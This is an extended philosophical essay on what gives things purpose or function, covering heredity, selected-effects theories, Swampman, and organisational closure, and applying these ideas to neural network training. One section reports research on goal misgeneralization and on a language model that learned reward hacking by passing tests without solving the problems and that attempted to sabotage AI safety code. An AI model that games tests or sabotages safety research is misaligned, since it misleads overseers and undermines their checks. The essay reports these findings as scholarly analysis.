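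The requirement that offspring be like their parents also needs qualifying. A fern scatters spores, and each spore grows into a small, flat plant that looks nothing like a fern. This plant produces the eggs and sperm from which new ferns grow, so a fern resembles its grandparents rather than its parents. Godfrey-Smith concludes that offspring needn't closely resemble their parents, as long as the form reliably returns in later generations. Berglas could amend his test to allow for this without losing anything important.

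Godfrey-Smith divides reproducers by where their reproductive machinery is. Simple reproducers, such as bacteria, contain their own. Collective reproducers, such as worms, consist of parts that can reproduce, in this case cells. Scaffolded reproducers, such as viruses and genes, depend on machinery outside themselves. He doesn't think the boundaries are sharp.

The environment can provide a scaffold for reproduction even where there is no machinery for it. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Ecological scaffolding* describes mats of microbes that grow at the surface of a pond. The mats can't float, so each forms around a reed and eventually collapses under its own weight. The reeds in effect divide the microbes into separate groups that can succeed or fail. If a mat can re-establish itself at its old reed or at new ones, something close to reproduction is happening among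 the mats, and natural selection can begin to act on them.

Scaffolded reproduction is a problem for Berglas because he located the worm's goal in its genes, and genes can't copy themselves without the cell's machinery. If a thing must do its own copying to have a goal, then the genes have none, and the goal has to belong to the worm. If it can rely on outside machinery, then viruses have goals too, and so might a computer program that people copy because it is useful.

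*Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents*, another LessWrong essay, suggests solving this by applying Godfrey-Smith's distinction to agency as well as reproduction. It defines a scaffolded agent as one that achieves its goals only by relying on "agentic machinery" that isn't its own. A person looking for a hammer has hands and a brain that can use many different tools, whereas a virus has to wait until it drifts against the right kind of cell. Depending on others to reproduce is therefore different from depending on others to act. The virus needs help with both, while a mule can act by itself but can't reproduce at all.

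### Crystals

Unlike a virus, a salt crystal can grow without a cell's help, but the heritability is zero, as it is for fires. If a salt crystal breaks in a strong salt solution, each piece can grow into a new crystal with the same cubic structure. But any salt crystal that forms in that solution will have this structure, whether or not it grew from a broken piece. The new crystals therefore resemble the original no more than they resemble other salt crystals.

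The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith suggested in the 1960s that the first genes on Earth were patterns of defects in clay crystals. Each new layer would copy the defects of the one below, and pieces that broke off would take the pattern with them. In 2007, the chemist Bart Kahr and his colleagues tested the general idea using crystals of a different substance. They cut up crystals that had defects and used the pieces as seeds for new ones. The old defects carried over, but the new crystals also had many additional ones, and Kahr judged the copying too inaccurate to carry information from one generation to the next.

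If a crystal copied its defects faithfully, and some patterns of defects made crystals grow or break up faster, the heredity view implies that it would have the beginnings of purpose. I don't think this is a strong reason to reject the view, since life presumably started with something about as unimpressive, but many people would take it as a reason to do so.

### An animal with no offspring

Berglas's criterion attributes purpose only to things that produce successors like themselves. A good crystal might meet it, but a mule does not, because mules are usually sterile. The criterion therefore classes the mule with rocks, as having no purpose, though a mule's purposes seem no more doubtful than a horse's.

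Like mules, worker honeybees generally do not reproduce. They gather food for a hive in which the queen and the drones reproduce. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Individuals*, describes a view on which organisms need not reproduce. On this view, an organism is a system of different parts that use energy to maintain the whole while its material comes and goes. Even a typical animal may not reproduce as a unit if we include the bacteria it needs for its metabolism, since many of those bacteria come from its surroundings rather than its parents.

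A defender of the heredity view could follow Berglas and appeal to genes. This works quite well for the worker bee, because the queen's offspring carry copies of many of the worker's genes, and feeding them helps those genes spread. But it works badly for the mule. Dawkins called a gene a dead-end replicator if it can't be the ancestor of an indefinitely long line of copies, which is true of all a mule's genes. A mule that escapes a wolf saves only copies that will die with it later. Its cells do reproduce, but running from the wolf is something the whole animal does.

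A better reply is that the mule's parents could reproduce, and that it inherited its fear and its legs from long lines of horses and donkeys that reproduced because they escaped danger. This explains why a mule has purposes and a volcano doesn't. But it makes the mule's purposes depend on its ancestry, whereas Berglas's criterion was based on what a thing can produce.

### From reproducing to trying to reproduce

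Even for a fertile worm, the fact that it reproduces doesn't by itself show that reproduction is its goal. One of Berglas's readers objected that this isn't what people ordinarily mean by a goal. Berglas had written that if the chess computer Deep Blue had played badly, its makers would have turned it off. The reader answered that Deep Blue still had no goal of existing. Its makers kept it running because they wanted good chess, but the program chose moves that led toward checkmate, and it would have chosen the same moves if they had planned to turn it off that evening.

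A limerick has heredity, variation and differences in success, but it isn't trying to do anything. In a review of Dawkins, Maynard Smith used it as an example of something that is copied from brain to brain when one person recites it to another. People recite funny limericks more often than dull ones, so a limerick is an active replicator in Dawkins's sense. People also change the words and pass on the changes.

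A couple who use contraception are pursuing sex, which usually led to children in the past, while taking care not to have them. When readers raised celibacy and people who sacrifice themselves for strangers as counterexamples, Berglas replied that such behaviour is rare. That would be a fair answer if he were claiming only that most people behave in ways that tend to spread their genes. It doesn't support a claim about what every agent is aiming at, and contraception is common.

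The most promising repair is to tie reproduction to functions rather than goals. The worm's goal is to reach the food. The function of its search is to help it leave offspring, whether or not anything in the worm is directed at offspring. A couple can then have goals that conflict with the function of their desires, just as plankton under a lamp can reach the brightness they seek without being any safer. The limerick's rhyme could have the function of making it memorable, although the limerick has no goals.

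This view drops the claim that heredity is enough for a goal, but it still explains why the world contains things as elaborate as worms. Heredity lets a population build up complicated parts that help their owners reproduce. The view leaves open whether a part gets its function from what it does for reproduction now or from what it did in the past. These two answers differ for the first machine that anyone builds on von Neumann's plan. Its copier helps it leave successors from the start, so the copier has a function on the first answer but not on the second, because no earlier copier did anything that explains why this one is there.

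## Purpose as the effect for which a thing was selected

Larry Wright gave the view that functions depend on the past its modern form in 1973, and Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, judged that much of the later debate had refined Wright's idea, even when the writers denied it. On Wright's analysis, the function of X is Z if:

1. X is there because it does Z, and
2. Z results from X's being there.

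Hearts pump blood, and they also thump. Both are effects of having a heart, so both meet the second condition, but only pumping meets the first. An animal whose heart pumped silently would have lived as long as its neighbours, while one whose heart thumped without moving blood would have died. Hearts are therefore there because they pump, and the thump is a side effect, even though doctors find it useful.

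### The leaking hose

In *Wright on Functions* (1976), Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who connects a laser to a supply of chlorine gas with a rubber hose. The hose springs a leak, and the gas knocks the scientist out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas is released because the leak is there. Wright's conditions therefore imply, absurdly, that the leak's function is to release gas.

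Robert Cummins had already raised a different objection to such explanations, which *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes. He argued that explaining the heart's presence by what it does appeals to "factors which are causally irrelevant to its presence". A heart has to exist before it can pump, so its pumping can't have caused it to exist.

Ruth Millikan, in a 1984 book, and Karen Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), answered both objections by distinguishing a thing's own effects from those of its ancestors. A newborn's heart has pumped very little, but the newborn has a heart partly because its ancestors' hearts pumped. In the formulation Buller treated as standard in 1998, a trait has the function of producing an effect if selection at some point favoured the trait over alternatives because it produced that effect. Releasing gas isn't the function of Boorse's leak, because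 the leak doesn't descend from earlier leaks and selection didn't favour it over other leaks for releasing gas.

The repaired theory may help explain why a trait exists in a population without explaining why any particular member has it. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which seem to deter biting flies. Striped zebras left more offspring because flies avoided them, which helps explain why stripes exist among zebras today. Garson doubts that this history explains why any particular zebra has stripes, since that depends on the zebra's inherited genes and its development. He thinks the explanation for the population is enough, because biologists who ask what stripes are for want to know about zebras in general.

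### Side effects and malfunction

We can't tell from heredity alone which of a thing's effects are its purposes. A worm's inherited gut digests bacteria, adds weight and takes up room. All three effects recur in every generation, but only digestion helps explain why worms with guts did better than worms without them.

The theory also explains how a part can have a function it cannot perform. A heart with a hole in it descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping, so pumping is its function whether or not its present structure lets it pump. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, argued that accounts of function that leave out history handle such parts badly. Garson compares having a function to being someone's sibling or an igneous rock, since nobody could discover either by examining only what a thing can do now.

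Selection can also stop favouring a trait. The ancestors of blind cave fish had eyes because seeing helped them, but sight stopped helping once the fish moved into the dark. Garson and others therefore count only recent selection, so a part can lose its function when the reason for keeping it disappears.

### Swampman

In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by coincidence, producing an exact molecular copy of him, which he called Swampman. Swampman's heart beats just as Davidson's does. But Swampman has no ancestors, so on the selected-effects view his heart has no function and would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. Most people find this hard to believe, since a surgeon could treat the two hearts in exactly the same way.

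Many defenders of the theory accept the conclusion. Millikan said she was offering something like a scientific definition, not analysing what people have in mind when they say "function". Chemists discovered that water is H₂O, and a liquid with different molecules would not be water even if it looked and tasted the same. Likewise, if functions turn out to be selected effects, an imaginary creature that merely seems to have functions is not a counterexample. This reply also answers the objection that William Harvey knew the heart's function more than two centuries before Darwin, because people could talk about water before they knew its composition. Neander thought Millikan was wrong to give up conceptual analysis. Neander offered the theory as an account of what modern biologists mean by "function", so it didn't depend on what Harvey had in mind either.

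Even if Swampman is too improbable to worry about, the same problem arises for useful novelties that do occur. *Selection is Inescapable*, a defence of the selected-effects view on the Brains Blog, reports an objection by Dong and Piccinini that new mutations and new artefacts are clearly functional before any evolutionary process has selected them. Suppose a mutation gives one bacterium an enzyme that breaks down an antibiotic. The enzyme saves the bacterium's life, but on that view it has no function until selection has favoured some of the bacterium's descendants for having it.

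It seems acceptable to call the first such enzyme a lucky accident, but it would be much stranger to say this of a new kind of tin-opener. Millikan treats artefacts separately, arguing that they can have a derived function. A thing has a derived function if something with a function of its own produces it as a means of performing that function. The new tin-opener would get its function from the human capacities that produced it, without needing a line of earlier tin-openers.

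In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* (2024), Ramana, Steve and John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents for AI safety, looked for an account that would give Swampman's heart a function. Ramana called evolution a "red herring", because it explains how a thing with a function came to exist but not what it means to have one. Wentworth proposed that a thing has a purpose if the shortest way to describe it is as doing as well as possible at some objective, within certain limits. If someone gathers driftwood that fits together into a nearly solid sphere, "pieces chosen to fit" describes the pile in far fewer words than a list of shapes would. This would be just as true if the tide had washed the same pieces up together.

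On this proposal, Swampman's heart has the same function as Davidson's. Steve objected that a complete description of the laws of physics and the universe's starting conditions might be the shortest description of everything, including hearts and rocks. Wentworth answered that the comparison should take for granted whatever the observer already knows. Observers with different knowledge could then disagree about what has a function, which the selected-effects view was supposed to prevent.

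Cummins's account avoids the problem more simply, because a part needs no history to contribute to a larger system's capacity. On this account, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping from its first beat. But the heart's thump also contributes to the body's capacity to make sounds, and pumping is the more important contribution only because of the capacity the investigator chooses to explain. Garson thinks biologists use "function" in both this sense and the historical one, and that only the historical sense allows for malfunction.

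### Selection without offspring

Neurons in an adult brain don't reproduce, so on Millikan's original theory they can't acquire new functions directly. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson, 2016) argues that this restriction is arbitrary. If one connection between neurons outlasts another because of something it does, that effect explains why it is still there, just as deterring flies explains why zebras have stripes. Garson calls this differential retention and also applies it to trial-and-error learning, as when a baby keeps using the cry that brings its father.

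The theory then seems to give rocks functions. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they resist erosion, but a rock that wears away has not malfunctioned. Garson first replied that selection needs a population whose members affect one another's chances, whereas rocks scattered on a beach erode separately. Neander offered the counterexample of a pile in which harder rocks grind down softer ones. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, and his critics responded with rocks in a landslide or a rock tumbler, where every rock hits many of the rest.

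Peter Schulte proposed that the members of a population must compete. When two hungry mice run for the same piece of food, the faster one gains by depriving the slower one of it. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one gains nothing and wears away a little itself. Garson's 2024 revision builds on this proposal by requiring that the members be of the same type and affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. Each member's use must make those resources easier or harder for others to use. Neurons can meet this condition by competing for the chemicals that keep them alive.

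The revision excludes the rocks, but it has trouble with a case that the philosopher Kenneth Schaffner raised against the traditional theory. A machine duplicates any ball bearing that falls into one of its gaps, and smooth bearings fall in more often, so they become more common. Intuitively, their smoothness has no function. But if there are only a few gaps, a bearing that occupies one keeps other bearings out of it, and the bearings seem to form a population in Garson's sense.

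Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, also objects that retention explains how one individual lasted, but not how a trait spread. Brandon Conley suggests keeping Millikan's theory and treating the functions of connections between neurons as derived functions, which come from the evolved mechanism that strengthens some connections and removes others. The choice between Garson and Conley matters for artificial neural networks because their weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a network responds, also change without reproducing.

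### Whether training is selection

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent. The algorithm measures the network's error on some examples, calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces it. For a single weight w, the rule is:

new w = w − (step size × slope of the error)

Gradient descent keeps only one value of a parameter w at a time and calculates which way to move it. Suppose the error is (w − 3)² and w starts at 1. The slope there is 2 × (1 − 3), or −4, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 1.4 and reduces the error from 4 to 2.56. A breeder would instead produce several variants of w, try them all and keep the best. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Optimisation selective versus predictive* therefore doubted that gradient descent is a selective process at all, since the post's other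 examples involve variation and selection.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that selection needs neither reproduction nor a population. On his account, a single system undergoes cumulative selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it. He illustrates this with a single combination lock that has 23 wheels of 26 letters. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10²⁵ years to hit a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even in the worst case, when the letters must come right in a fixed order.

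Arthur includes neural networks among his examples, but gradient descent fits his conditions loosely. Chance affects which examples the network sees at each step, but the step itself follows the calculated slope. Arthur also defines an adaptation as a feature that makes a state last longer. Weights change slowly wherever the slope is gentle, which can happen where the error is high as well as where it is low. Settled weights are therefore weak evidence that the weights are useful for anything.

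Selection may also occur inside the network during training. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random initial weights as the variation, from which gradient descent amplifies the patterns that reduce error and diminishes the rest. This could satisfy Garson's requirement of a shared resource. Once one group of weights starts to correct a certain error, less of that error remains to strengthen other groups, so the groups would compete for it somewhat as mice compete for food. But it is unclear where one group ends and the next begins, and researchers would have to find such groups before anyone could say that they form a population.

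Developers also select in the ordinary sense when they train several versions of a model and keep the best. Even if training were not selection, the weights would still have derived functions under Conley's approach, through the people who designed the training. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, another LessWrong post, traces a language model's purposes this way, from gradient descent to the humans who developed it and then to evolution.

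Gradient descent is a poor match for natural selection, but it shares the feature that makes selection useful for explaining functions. Trained weights have their present values because of how earlier values affected the error, which is a good reason to say that they have functions, whether or not we call the process selection.

### What training selects for

Most philosophers who apply this theory to language models want to know what the models' internal states represent. They start from teleosemantics, the view that what a state represents depends on its function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that training is a form of artificial selection, which retains weight configurations that reduce prediction error, and that the trained weights therefore have functions. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise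 uses a model's training history to determine what counts as success.

But the early stages of training reward a model only for predicting the next word or word fragment in existing text. If people often repeat a false claim, a model that completes the sentence falsely has done what training selected it to do. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) concludes that functions directed at the world are arguably difficult to find in this stage. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a similarly modest result for an older and simpler technique, which represents each word as a list of numbers. On his analysis, these lists describe the contexts in which words appear.

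Later training could add other functions. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, looks for them in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares adding functions in this way to the history of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy.

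This doesn't guarantee that telling the truth becomes one of the model's functions. If the judges cannot tell a correct answer from a confident mistake, training favours both. On the selected-effects view, a model's functions depend on what training rewarded, and developers can be wrong about what that was.

### When the pursued goal is not the selected effect

Even if we knew everything that training rewarded, we would not know from that alone what the trained system pursues. In the dialogue with Wentworth, Ramana made the general point that a process selecting things by one criterion can produce things with goals, which need not match that criterion.

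A trained agent can pursue something other than what it was rewarded for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded for getting the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still avoid the obstacles, but it usually ran to the right-hand end, where the coin had been.

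On the selected-effects view, the function of the agent's running is most naturally described as getting coins, because getting coins earned the reward. Judging by its behaviour, the agent's goal is to reach the end of the level. Its function and goal therefore differ, as the plankton's do. Someone could object that reaching the end also preceded every reward, so training selected for that just as much. But by the same reasoning, the function of a frog's tongue would be to catch any small dark speck, even though it was the flies among those specks that fed the frog's ancestors.

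The CoinRun agent was a small network that could only play a game. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a related gap in a large language model. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave the model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating could earn the reward. The model learned to pass the tests without solving the problems. In a separate evaluation, it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research about 12 per cent of the time, although training had never rewarded sabotage.

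In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in nearly every case, but its misbehaviour outside the programming tasks fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The sabotage may show that the first model had acquired a goal, or only that it had learned to act like a character who cheats. Either way, training rewarded the same cheating in both versions, but the models behaved very differently outside the programming tasks.

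## Purpose as a system's upkeep of itself

On the self-maintenance view, a system has a purpose because of what it does to keep itself in existence. An organism's activity helps keep it alive, so the organism, unlike a thermostat, has something to lose when that activity fails. Unlike the selected-effects view, this account explains purpose by how a system works now rather than by its ancestry.

### Kant's tree

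Immanuel Kant gave the idea its classic form in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790), where he described an organism as both cause and effect of itself. In his example, a tree maintains its species by producing other trees. It also produces itself as an individual, because it grows by converting what it absorbs into its own kind of material, whereas a wall grows only when someone adds bricks. The tree's parts also maintain one another. The tree makes the leaves, but the leaves also feed the tree, which will die if it loses them repeatedly.

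Kant contrasted organisms with watches. A wheel in a watch can move another wheel but can't produce one, and a watch can't replace a missing part. As Nahas explains, Kant thought that organisms and artefacts both have an intricate order that matter would be very unlikely to take on by itself. But only an organism has parts that are each both a means and an end for the others. For Kant this was a claim about how we have to think of organisms, and his successors have tried to turn it into a claim about how organisms work.

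### From self-production to closure

In the early 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living system as a network of processes that makes its own components, which keep the network running and separate it from its surroundings. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". A cell is the standard example, because its chemistry makes the membrane that holds the chemistry together.

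When Maturana and Varela introduced autopoiesis, they thought biology could do without purposes, which they saw as part of an observer's description and not of the organism. Varela later changed his mind. In a 2002 paper, he and Andreas Weber drew on Kant to argue that self-production gives organisms purposes of their own.

Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that the theory of autopoiesis leaves unclear what has to depend on what. Circular chains of causes are common outside biology. Rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and water evaporates from the sea to become rain, but hardly anyone thinks rain falls in order to feed rivers.

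They built their answer from two earlier proposals. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen had distinguished the material that a process transforms from whatever brings the transformation about. He claimed that a system is an organism if and only if it produces everything in it that brings such transformations about. Stuart Kauffman, who works on the origins of life, had connected the idea to physics. A steam engine does work because a cylinder and piston channel the expansion of hot steam, but someone has to supply the cylinder and piston. An organism uses some of its work to rebuild the structures that do the channelling.

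### What counts as a constraint

Montévil and Mossio call these structures constraints. Suppose that A turns into B. Something else, C, is a constraint on this process over a certain timescale if:

1. the process goes differently because of C, and
2. the features of C that make the difference stay the same over that timescale.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They carry oxygen close to every cell, whereas without them it would only diffuse through the body, and their shape is the same afterwards. An enzyme, a molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction, also meets both. The reaction might take centuries without it, and although the enzyme changes briefly while it holds the reacting molecules, it then returns to its original form. Food is not a constraint on digestion, because digestion uses it up.

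Montévil and Mossio argue that the constraint in the heart is its architecture, including its chambers and electrical pathways, which directs energy into the blood and is almost unchanged after each beat. The energy comes from chemicals stored in the heart's muscle cells, and each beat uses up some of those chemicals. This is their reply to the objection that the heart is a counterexample because it seems to give its own energy to the blood.

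Over longer periods, constraints wear out. One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that makes or repairs the first. A cell's enzymes, for example, depend on its ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and on the strands of RNA that carry the instructions. Both count as constraints because assembling an enzyme doesn't use them up. A set of constraints has closure if each one depends on another in the set and helps maintain another in the set. Matter and energy must still flow through a system that has closure.

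This condition is easier to meet than Rosen's because Montévil and Mossio allow constraints to depend on things outside the set, as long as the constraints also depend on one another. For example, vitamin B12 seems to be a constraint in humans, since it helps some enzymes work and the reactions don't use it up. But only microbes can make it, so on a strict reading of Rosen, humans would not be organisms.

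### A cell and a candle flame

A simplified cell has a membrane, ribosomes, and enzymes that make lipids, the fatty molecules in the membrane. The membrane keeps the cell's contents from drifting away. As it loses lipids, the enzymes make new ones from raw materials, so the membrane depends on the enzymes. The enzymes also break down over time, and the ribosomes can replace them only while the membrane keeps the ribosomes and their ingredients together, so the enzymes depend on the membrane too. The ribosomes depend on the membrane in the same way, because the cell must also rebuild them.

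If someone poisons the lipid-making enzymes, the cell's membrane will gradually weaken and let ingredients escape. The ribosomes will then make fewer enzymes, and the enzymes will make even fewer lipids.

A candle flame also depends on a circle of causes. Its heat melts the wax, the wick draws the liquid up, and the heat turns it to vapour, which burns and gives off more heat. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) classes candles with tornadoes and the water cycle, as systems that have a closure of processes but not necessarily a closure of constraints. In a flame, each process brings about the next, but a candle-maker supplied the wick that channels the wax, and the flame slowly destroys it, whereas a cell makes and replaces many of the parts that channel its own processes.

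The psychologist and philosopher Mark Bickhard also distinguishes organisms from flames by what they can do when their circumstances change. He counts a candle flame as self-maintaining, because it keeps itself hot enough to burn and draws in fresh air. But when the wax runs low, it has no other way to keep going. A bacterium keeps swimming in the same direction while the sugar concentration around it rises, and tumbles into a new direction when the concentration falls. Bickhard calls the bacterium recursively self-maintaining, because it changes how it maintains itself to suit the conditions.

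His distinction doesn't coincide with closure. A very simple cell could rebuild all its parts in one fixed way, whatever happened around it. It would have closure but be no better than the flame at responding to a shortage.

### Storms, riverbeds and panic attacks

A hurricane is harder to exclude than a candle flame. Its winds increase evaporation from the sea, the vapour condenses and releases heat, and the heat drives the winds. The storm's spiral shape also directs the air that sustains it, and that shape, unlike a candle's wick, has no maker. Even a river forms its own channel by eroding the ground it flows over.

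In 2009, Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno responded to such cases by requiring a division of labour. They argued that a part has a function only if the system produces several different structures that contribute to its upkeep in different ways. The river fails this test because it has only its bed, which would still be there if the river dried up. The hurricane is less clear, because we could describe the ring of cloud around its eye and the outflow of air at its top either as separate structures with separate effects or as two regions of a single flow.

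In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2014) argue that a circle of causes gives a system purposes only if the system constrains itself. They consider such closure highly unlikely outside biology, but acknowledge continuing controversy over whether systems such as storms, which hold their shape only while energy flows through them, determine themselves in some simpler way. A defender of their account could accept that a hurricane has a faint form of purpose. That would be less of a problem than attributing purpose to everything stable, since a rock and a marble in a bowl would still have none.

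Justin Garson raised a different kind of counterexample. Panic attacks make people more nervous, which makes further attacks more likely, so panic disorder helps keep itself going. The leak in Boorse's laboratory does the same by knocking out the scientist who would have mended it. Yet neither effect seems to be a function.

These are good objections to the claim that anything that perpetuates itself has a function, but the organisational account, the theory based on closure, requires more. A part must help maintain the larger system that produces it. The leak doesn't help rebuild the hose, and panic attacks don't help keep the person alive. Moreno and Mossio can also explain what goes wrong in panic disorder, because they distinguish the processes that keep a body running from those that regulate them. The heart races as it would in an emergency, but the regulation is faulty because there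 is no emergency.

### How upkeep sets a standard

On the self-maintenance view, an activity is good for a system if the system depends on it to keep existing, and bad if it undermines what the system depends on. Barandiaran and Rama apply this to the heart in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, lungs and other organs rely on it to do so, and it relies on them in turn. The other organs also determine how much pumping is enough. Similarly, someone who has just held their breath for two minutes needs to breathe faster than someone who hasn't.

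A weak heart therefore falls short of what the rest of the body needs, and we can see this without knowing anything about its ancestors. Swampman's heart has a function as soon as his body depends on it. The mutant bacterium's new enzyme has a function as soon as it protects the cell that made it. On the selected-effects view, the enzyme has no function until the bacterium's descendants prosper.

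The account has more difficulty with a part the body no longer depends on, such as a failed kidney whose work the other kidney has taken over. On the selected-effects view, the failed kidney is still supposed to filter blood. A defender of the organisational account could reply that the body depends on kidneys in general and that the failed organ is still a kidney. But the organ does nothing, so its activity can't make it a kidney, and the most obvious alternative is to appeal to its history.

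Bedau thought that a plant has interests and a whirlpool does not, but offered no theory of value to explain why. Closure could partly explain the difference, since the plant rebuilds the structures that keep it alive. *Life as Plasmas* (2026) even calls it "a causal fact" that an organism's parts exist for the sake of the whole.

The membrane would fail without the enzymes. A critic can accept this causal fact and still ask why it is good for the cell to continue. The best reply is that the view identifies what the cell has to do to go on doing anything, and doesn't imply that the world is better for containing the cell. This requirement comes from the cell's own organisation, not from an observer's interests. The deepest disagreement about this view is probably over whether meeting the requirement is good for the cell or only necessary for it to continue.

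### The mule, the salmon and the soldier

The self-maintenance view easily accounts for the mule, which was a serious problem for the heredity view. A mule digests food, heals its wounds and runs from wolves, and these activities help keep it alive whether or not it has offspring.

But reproduction, the heredity view's best case, is hard to explain in terms of self-maintenance. Pacific salmon use up their reserves swimming upstream and spawning, and die soon afterwards. If a part has a function only when it helps maintain the animal, a salmon's eggs seem to have no more function than a tumour.

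Saborido, Mossio and Moreno answered in 2011 that a self-maintaining organisation can outlast an individual. On their view, parent and offspring are successive stages of one continuing organisation, and eggs contribute to its upkeep by producing the next stage. This recalls Kant's remark that a tree keeps its species going, but it stretches the idea of closure, because the young salmon depended on their mother's body to make the eggs, while nothing in her body depends on them. A defender also has to explain what makes the two fish stages of the same organisation. If the defender answers that one came from the other and resembles it, they are relying on the main idea of the heredity view.

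Self-sacrifice raises a similar problem. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, and a soldier may throw himself on a grenade to save his friends. Both seem to act for a purpose, though the act ends their self-maintenance. For the bee, we could look for closure in the hive, where the workers, the queen and the comb help to maintain one another. Mossio and Bich concede that closure might exist in systems larger than an organism, such as ecosystems. But this explanation seems to fit the soldier less well, because his friends can live without him and he might have done the same for strangers.

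A more promising reply is that only systems that maintain themselves have purposes, but not every purpose has to be self-maintenance. The soldier can act only because his body has kept itself alive until now. This seems right, but self-maintenance would then explain only which systems have purposes of their own, not what those purposes are.

Nahas makes the related criticism that the organisational account concentrates on how intrinsic purpose can exist physically, and as a result restricts what organisms' purposes can be. Nahas proposes that an agent is a system that pursues a way of life, made up of many activities that fit together over its life cycle. Spawning and then dying is part of a salmon's way of life, even though it does the salmon no good. This proposal fits the salmon better, but we would need to know what counts as a way of life before using it to decide a hard case such as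 the hurricane.

### Goals in behaviour

Barandiaran and Rama argue that an animal's goals come from the organisation of its behaviour, which they think also maintains itself. A habit strengthens the connections in the brain and muscles that make it likely to recur. They say that a single habit is more like a parasite than a subject. But an animal has many habits that support one another, and together these form an identity that the animal can preserve or lose. Behaviour can therefore have standards of its own, even though it needs a living body.

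One account describes goals as second-order constraints, because a goal shapes how an animal combines habits that already constrain its movements. Someone who wants a cold drink may walk to the fridge, find none there and go to a shop. The goal changes which movements they are likely to make next, rather than pushing them along as one billiard ball pushes another.

This is close to calling a goal an attractor, a state toward which a system tends, like the bottom of the marble's bowl. Barandiaran and Rama see two problems with stopping there. If wherever a system ends up is its goal, it can never fail, and the main goal of every organism is to die. Goals also stop attracting us once we reach them. Barandiaran and Rama therefore compare behaviour to a ball rolling on an elastic sheet, which changes shape as the ball moves. They set requirements for the beginning, middle and end of an action:

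- **Beginning:** The goal must shape the behaviour from the time it starts. If someone out walking happens to find a 50-euro note, they weren't walking in order to find it, but they do bend down in order to pick it up.
- **Middle:** The animal must be able to correct for disturbances and get around obstacles.
- **End:** Success or failure must affect what the animal does next. After succeeding, it moves on to something else. After failing, it tries again, changes its method, or gives up in a way that makes sense given its other goals.

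The middle requirement is close to Nagel's plasticity and persistence. The last one is new, and it excludes a broken washing machine that repeats the same cycle whatever happens to the clothes.

### The infant who looks in the wrong place

Barandiaran and Rama test their account on a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants of about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A while the infant watches, and the infant finds it. They repeat this at least three times. Then the experimenter hides the toy at place B, again in full view. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant searches at A. The mistake is more likely after more rounds at A and, up to a point, after a longer delay. Older infants need a longer delay before they make it.

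Barandiaran and Rama follow the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, who explain the infant's error as a conflict between two tendencies. The earlier searches have built up a habit of moving toward A, while a fading memory of the latest hiding draws the infant toward B. The error is a failure of coordination, in which the infant may look toward B while moving toward A. Not knowing where the toy is would not by itself explain why infants don't reliably make the mistake when the experimenter measures where they look instead of where they reach, or why they do much better at B if they are standing instead of sitting.

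This lets Barandiaran and Rama say, without appealing to evolution, that the infant has made a mistake. The habit of going to A is working normally, but it no longer fits the infant's other movements or the goal of getting the toy. If an experimenter moves the box at A while the infant is crawling to it, the infant changes course. After a failed search, infants look more at the people around them, as if they had expected to find something.

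The evidence is weaker for what infants do immediately after failing, which Barandiaran and Rama consider the most revealing stage of an action. They found few published records of it because experimenters usually start the next round. Psychologists told them that some infants go straight from A to B. The experiment also doesn't show that self-maintenance explains the infants' behavior. The infants clearly want the toy, but not necessarily because getting it helps to preserve a network of habits. Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge that other theorists could describe the infant's readiness to respond to success or failure as an internal representation of possible outcomes.

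Researchers have found the same error in cats, dogs, horses and donkeys, and also in mules.

### Autonomy, goal-directedness, agency and open-endedness

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) distinguishes four conditions that biologists and philosophers often conflate, because a system could maintain itself without having goals, or have goals without being able to plan.

| Condition | What the system does | What falls short |
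|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | It regenerates the constraints that it needs to continue. | A flame or a vortex, which doesn't rebuild the structures that sustain it |
| Goal-directedness | It counteracts disturbances in ways that help to preserve its own organisation. | A device that holds a target someone else set |
| Agency | It uses internal states that it maintains itself to adjust its behaviour before a possible future arrives. | A regulator that only responds to present errors |
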